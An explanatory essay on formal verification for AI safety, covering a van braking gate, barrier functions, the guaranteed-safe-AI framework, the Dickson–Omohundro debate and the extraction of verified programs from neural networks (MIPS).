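Suppose the road is wet and the van can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs about 77 m to stop, but the gate still calculates with 5 m/s² and waits until the lorry is 51 m away. The van hits the lorry at about 12 m/s (45 km/h). The theorem is still true because it covers only vans that can brake at 5 m/s², so checking the proof again would not have revealed the problem.

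The engineers could set *b* to 3 permanently, which would mean longer gaps on dry roads. But ice might allow only 1 m/s², and then the van would need 210 m. The engineers could instead measure the grip and adjust *b*, but then the guarantee would depend on the grip sensor. It already depends on whatever measures the distance to the lorry. This is often a camera with another neural network to interpret the pictures, so the gate itself may rely on an unverified network. If that network misses the lorry, the gate calculates the distance to the next object along the road.

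A second sensor helps if it fails independently of the first. Two sensors that each miss one lorry in a thousand would then both miss the same lorry once in a million. But fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so in practice they would both miss the same lorry much more often.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. For the van, the world model is the stopping formula with its values for *t* and *b*, and the specification is that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero.

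Without a world model, one can only prove things about outputs, for example that a van's steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees. One can't prove that the van won't hit anything, because that depends on what happens after the output.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
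| World model (0 to 5) | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: tests that would cover every possible input if they ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

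Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 8, tests run for any finite time come with a figure for how much they haven't covered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a full proof. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

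The world model can also be uncertain. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The formula gives stronger guarantees over shorter periods. Suppose the model is wrong once in a million steps, and the van makes ten decisions a second. The bound is 99.94% for one minute, but only about 42% for a whole day. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode. They also want monitors that compare the world model's predictions with events and hand over to a simpler backup system when the two differ. The backup has to be good at stopping safely, because simply switching off the controller of a moving vehicle would be unsafe.

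People are the hardest thing to model. The paper suggests listing everything they might do and requiring safety in every case, instead of predicting what they will do. For the van, this could mean assuming that any pedestrian may run towards the road at 3 m/s at any moment. From 20 m/s the van takes 4.5 s to stop, and in that time a pedestrian can cover 13.5 m. The gate would therefore have to slow the van whenever anyone was within 13.5 m of its lane, which on a city street is nearly always. At a van speed of 5 m/s, the distance falls to 4.5 m. The guarantee would be valid, but few customers would want a van that has to drive so slowly through every town.

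Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This seems right. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow. The AI's model might be unreadable to people, and a verifier has to cover every plan that could work, while an attacker needs only one.

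### The gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan

Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme applied this framework to the most capable models. It starts from the weakness of ordinary testing, which estimates how often a model behaves unsafely on a finite list of questions. A user can always ask something that isn't on the list, or connect several copies of the model in a way the testers never tried. The thesis asks for a limit *p* on the risk that holds separately for every plausible starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I*:

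$$\forall C \in I, \quad \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid C) \le p.$$

The *gatekeeper* meant to establish this would itself contain AI. One adapted frontier model would build an auditable world model of the application and write specifications from it, with human experts supervising. Another would search for proofs that bound the probability of harm and pass them to a formally verified proof checker. A training process would then turn a powerful general model into a network that is easier to verify, for instance by pruning or distillation.

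Unlike the braking gate, which checks each action and never examines the network, ARIA's gatekeeper was to prove something about the network before anyone deployed it. It would therefore have faced the size limits of today's network verifiers. Dalrymple partly allowed for these limits by accepting verifiers from level 7, where estimates become correct only in the limit of unlimited computing.

He also had a political aim, which was to convince governments and companies that they could limit AI to uses behind such guarantees for less than 15 years and still get more than 5% of its potential economic value. He argued that rivals would then have a rational reason to agree to wait. ARIA no longer counts on such an agreement being reached in time.

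### Certificates that a network can learn

For the van, a single formula establishes safety in every situation. Let *D* be the distance to the obstacle and *r* the part of the delay that remains, which is 0.5 s until the gate orders braking and then runs down to 0. Define

$$B = D - vr - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If *B* is at least 0, the van can stop in time. During the delay, *D* and *vr* both shrink by *v* metres per second. Once the brakes take effect, *D* and *v*²/2*b* both shrink at that rate. So *B* stays constant throughout the braking. A crash would require *B* to be negative, so the van doesn't crash.

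Engineers call such a formula a *barrier function*. In general it has to meet three conditions:

1. It is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. It is negative in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where it is at least 0, some available action keeps it there.

A gate can then pass any action that keeps *B* at 0 or above. The conditions involve only the formula and the world model, so the size of the network that proposes the actions doesn't matter.

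A barrier function is a *certificate*, meaning it is hard to find but much easier to check. A student can find one for a van. Describing a small four-rotor drone takes twelve numbers (its position, speed, tilt and rotation, in three directions each), and gusts of wind push it off course, so guessing a formula is unlikely to work. Engineers can instead train a second, smaller neural network to act as *B*. They penalise it for breaking the three conditions at sampled states, then have a verifier look for a violation anywhere. If the verifier finds one, they add that state to the training data and repeat.

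Some certificates limit a probability where certainty is impossible. Suppose a function *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average never increases from one step to the next. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the system ever becomes unsafe}) \le V(\text{start}).$$

If *V* is 0.001 at the start, the risk is at most one in a thousand, however long the system runs.

The conditions are hard to check everywhere. If a verifier has to cut the range of each of twelve variables into ten pieces, it has 10¹² boxes to check. When *B* is itself a neural network, people again have to trust a network verifier, though for a far smaller network. The method suits machines with a few dozen variables and known physics.

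### Proofs and the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs of this kind won't protect people from the AI dangers that matter most. He mainly criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro, whose *Provably safe systems* makes bolder claims than the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, although he treats the two papers as much the same. Omohundro replied at length, and most of the exchange concerns five points.

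Dickson's basic objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and the physical world isn't made of them. Omohundro points to the world's five million bridges. Engineers design them using equations and tables of material strength, many have stood for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. One could write the engineers' rules in Lean and require a proof that every new design follows them. Anyone could check that proof without trusting the designer.

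This shows that models can be good enough, but bridge rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts that protection against hostile AI requires a much higher standard than current engineering. His example of bad engineering, the container ship that lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, shows how hard that standard is to meet. A circuit diagram doesn't show the ways the power supply can fail, so someone has to decide to include its failure in the model and choose which causes to cover. He agrees that no proof can prevent physical breakdowns, and says the aim is to limit how likely they are and how much damage they do.

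He also appeals to physics, since the known laws appear to cover everything that happens in ordinary life. That may well be true, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a van from the laws of particles, let alone that of a crowd. His better argument is that proofs often don't require a simulation. For a weight *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, the total energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

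never changes if there is no friction, so the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the centre, however long one waits. Barrier functions use the same trick. It requires a quantity that stays put or moves in a known direction, and for societies and minds nobody has found one.

Dickson next argues that the worst AI dangers involve bodies and societies, which are far too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate its effects on a human being for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection and estimates that microbiology would need about a thousand years of further progress.

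Omohundro replies that he wants something much simpler, a DNA synthesiser that refuses any sequence without a digital signature from a responsible authority. Proving that a machine does this requires no knowledge of biology. I find this convincing, but whoever signs still has to judge which sequences are safe, and a committee can approve a dangerous one by mistake. Dickson's criticism does apply to one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI verifies that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. Elsewhere they ask only for machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and a commenter on the post fairly complained that Dickson had attacked the harder version.

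It is much easier to prove that a program resists attack than to prove that it never harms anything else. Omohundro's critics asked how one could prove that a program does no damage elsewhere on the internet. Ordinary database requests might trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server, and no proof could rule this out without a description of that server.

Measurement is another problem, because even a perfect model needs accurate starting data. Dickson notes that mapping one-millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. This objection seems decisive for bodies and minds, but a proof about a machine can cover a range of starting conditions. If the van's distance sensor can be wrong by 2 m, the gate subtracts 2 m from the reading. Omohundro's general answer is that people shouldn't deploy a system whose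 risks they can't limit. That rule is reasonable for a new drone, but it would also forbid every chatbot in use today.

Dickson expects AI to help too late. He grants that it will get better at proofs, but thinks that experts have already spent millions of hours on the modelling without success, and that AI at the level of a human expert wouldn't change this quickly. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. Those predictions have held up well, given what general models have since done in Lean, but they concern proofs, where Dickson already expected progress. It is still unclear whether AI can build trustworthy models of messy systems, and there will be less evidence on this because ARIA decided to stop funding a second round of physical applications.

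Someone who buys a synthesiser with a proof that it never makes smallpox still has to check that the machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Dickson concludes that this would take thorough and repeated inspections. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, so that it can no longer sign anything or pass as genuine. That should make inspections less frequent, but somebody would still have to check the factory.

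Such hardware also has to withstand attacks that its designers' model leaves out. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until nearby bits flip, although in the designers' model reading memory changes nothing. Omohundro uses the attack to argue that chip designers should use more detailed models that include electrical behaviour. The attack supports Dickson's position equally well, because people learned about the missing detail from the attack itself.

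Omohundro wrongly claims that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. The theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that hold in every structure that fits the axioms. A program can be safe even if the axioms neither prove nor disprove that it is. Pérez-Acle's result on gatekeepers implies that no checkable set of rules covers all such cases.

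Omohundro first wants software, chips and cryptography that resist attack by AI. Dickson's position is fairly close to this, because he also wants more verified code in power plants and water treatment. He is right that this would not address most of the dangers he lists.

### What people have demonstrated on real machines

Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that certain internal faults would not make its software fail. They proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or the chance of a successful landing. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

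In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Their model includes the motion of two aircraft and assumes that the pilots follow the advice and that nothing on the aircraft breaks. The researchers used simulations to study some of the problems that the proofs revealed. Engineers verify parts of the onboard software in self-driving cars against approximate models of traffic, but no manufacturer offers a proof that its cars won't crash.

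These systems have precise rules, few variables and physics that engineers understand well. None of them has a general AI model in charge. Before it turned to cybersecurity, ARIA had hoped to show a certified controller that beat existing methods at a task such as balancing an electricity grid, first in simulation and then in real use. As far as is publicly known, no one has yet gone beyond planning a gate that uses an audited world model and proofs about consequences to guard a frontier model running physical equipment.

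### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro's paper also proposes using a neural network only for learning, which networks are very good at, and then replacing it with verified code. The network first learns a task. AI tools then work out what it has learned and rewrite this as an ordinary program, a prover shows that the program meets a specification, and only the program goes into use. Dalrymple and colleagues list this as a complement to their own approach and add that one could replace only the most important modules of a system.

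In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built an automatic version called MIPS for tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into another list. They used *recurrent* networks, which read a list one entry at a time and carry a set of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on a large test. It then simplifies the network's numbers without changing what the network computes, and examines the hidden states that occur. These usually form a pattern. For example, if a hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, and

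$$1.7,\; 3.2,\; 6.2,\; 7.7 \;=\; 1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2.$$

The network is apparently storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 in encoded form. Once MIPS has found these numbers, it lists how each step changes them and searches for the simplest formula that fits the list.

For a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into just four clusters, which is enough to store two bits. MIPS produced a program with these lines at its centre:

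```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, `b` is the carry, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program outputs 0 and carries 1 twice, then outputs 1. The digits come out from right to left, so the result is 100, or 4. The network learned this method, the same one children use to add on paper, from examples alone.

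Michaud and colleagues then proved in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. One can see why from a single equation. At every step,

$$b + c + d = \mathrm{next\_a} + 2 \times \mathrm{next\_b},$$

so nothing gets lost between one column and the next. The researchers did the proof by hand, though, and hope that others will automate it.

### How far extraction has got

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading general model, solved 30 when it received an example and wrote a program directly. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS failed, so together they solved 43.

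The 62 tasks exclude any that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 52% success rate applies only to tasks already suited to the method. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo was also uneven, because the language model got three attempts with a single pair of ten-number lists, while the networks trained on 4,096 examples at a time for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't show MIPS to be better than a language model, only that MIPS can do some things the model can't.

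The method was fragile. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it failed to extract a program that finds the largest number so far. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the list of steps, so no simple formula fitted any more. In other cases, such as finding the digit that occurred most often, the network used continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, and MIPS couldn't convert them.

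The networks were also tiny. The largest hidden state had 81 numbers, and 16 of the tasks needed only one. The paper leaves transformers and much larger networks for future work. In the best-known later research on transformers in this area, Gross, Wu and their colleagues prove facts about very small models without converting them into programs. Nobody appears to have extracted a verified program from anything close to a frontier language model.

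General models can now write short programs directly from a specification and prove them correct in Lean or Dafny. If a task has a short program and a clear specification, there is little reason to train a network and extract a program from it. Extraction would be most valuable where a network has learned something that neither people nor language models know how to write down, but those tasks are also likely to lack a specification. Addition is easy to specify, but someone who extracted a readable program for recognising pedestrians would still have no formal definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

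### Tegmark's conjecture

Tegmark is more hopeful, conjecturing that as AI becomes more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of a network's abilities as verified programs. In a talk, he calls the adder a toy example but concludes from it that the task is probably not impossible. He then proposes that governments ban artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds.

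The conjecture has some merit. A more intelligent AI would be better at reverse-engineering networks, and its mistakes would do little harm because a proof checker would reject false claims about the resulting program. Networks also sometimes learn a clean general method when they train for longer, as the binary adder did, and such a method is easier to extract than many special cases.

But better tools don't necessarily extract a larger share of what a network does. If today's tools can extract 30 of the 100 things a network does, and better tools can extract 200 of the 1,000 things its successor does, the tools extract almost seven times as much, but the share falls from 30% to 20%. More intelligence improves the tools, but it also adds to what there is to extract, and nobody has measured which grows faster.

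Some abilities may have no short program. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a good way of playing it, and that the axioms of geometry are shorter than a program that proves theorems from them well. A program that faithfully reproduced a strong chess network might run to millions of lines, most of them about particular kinds of position. A prover might be able to show that the program makes only legal moves, but that wouldn't mean it plays well. A gate that checks each move against the rules would also guarantee legal moves, without extracting a program from the network.

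This suggests using extraction for the parts of a system that follow definite rules and keeping the rest behind a gate. In the van, a verified program could choose the speed and plan the route while a neural network interpreted the camera pictures. Whether the van stopped for the lorry would still depend on that network.
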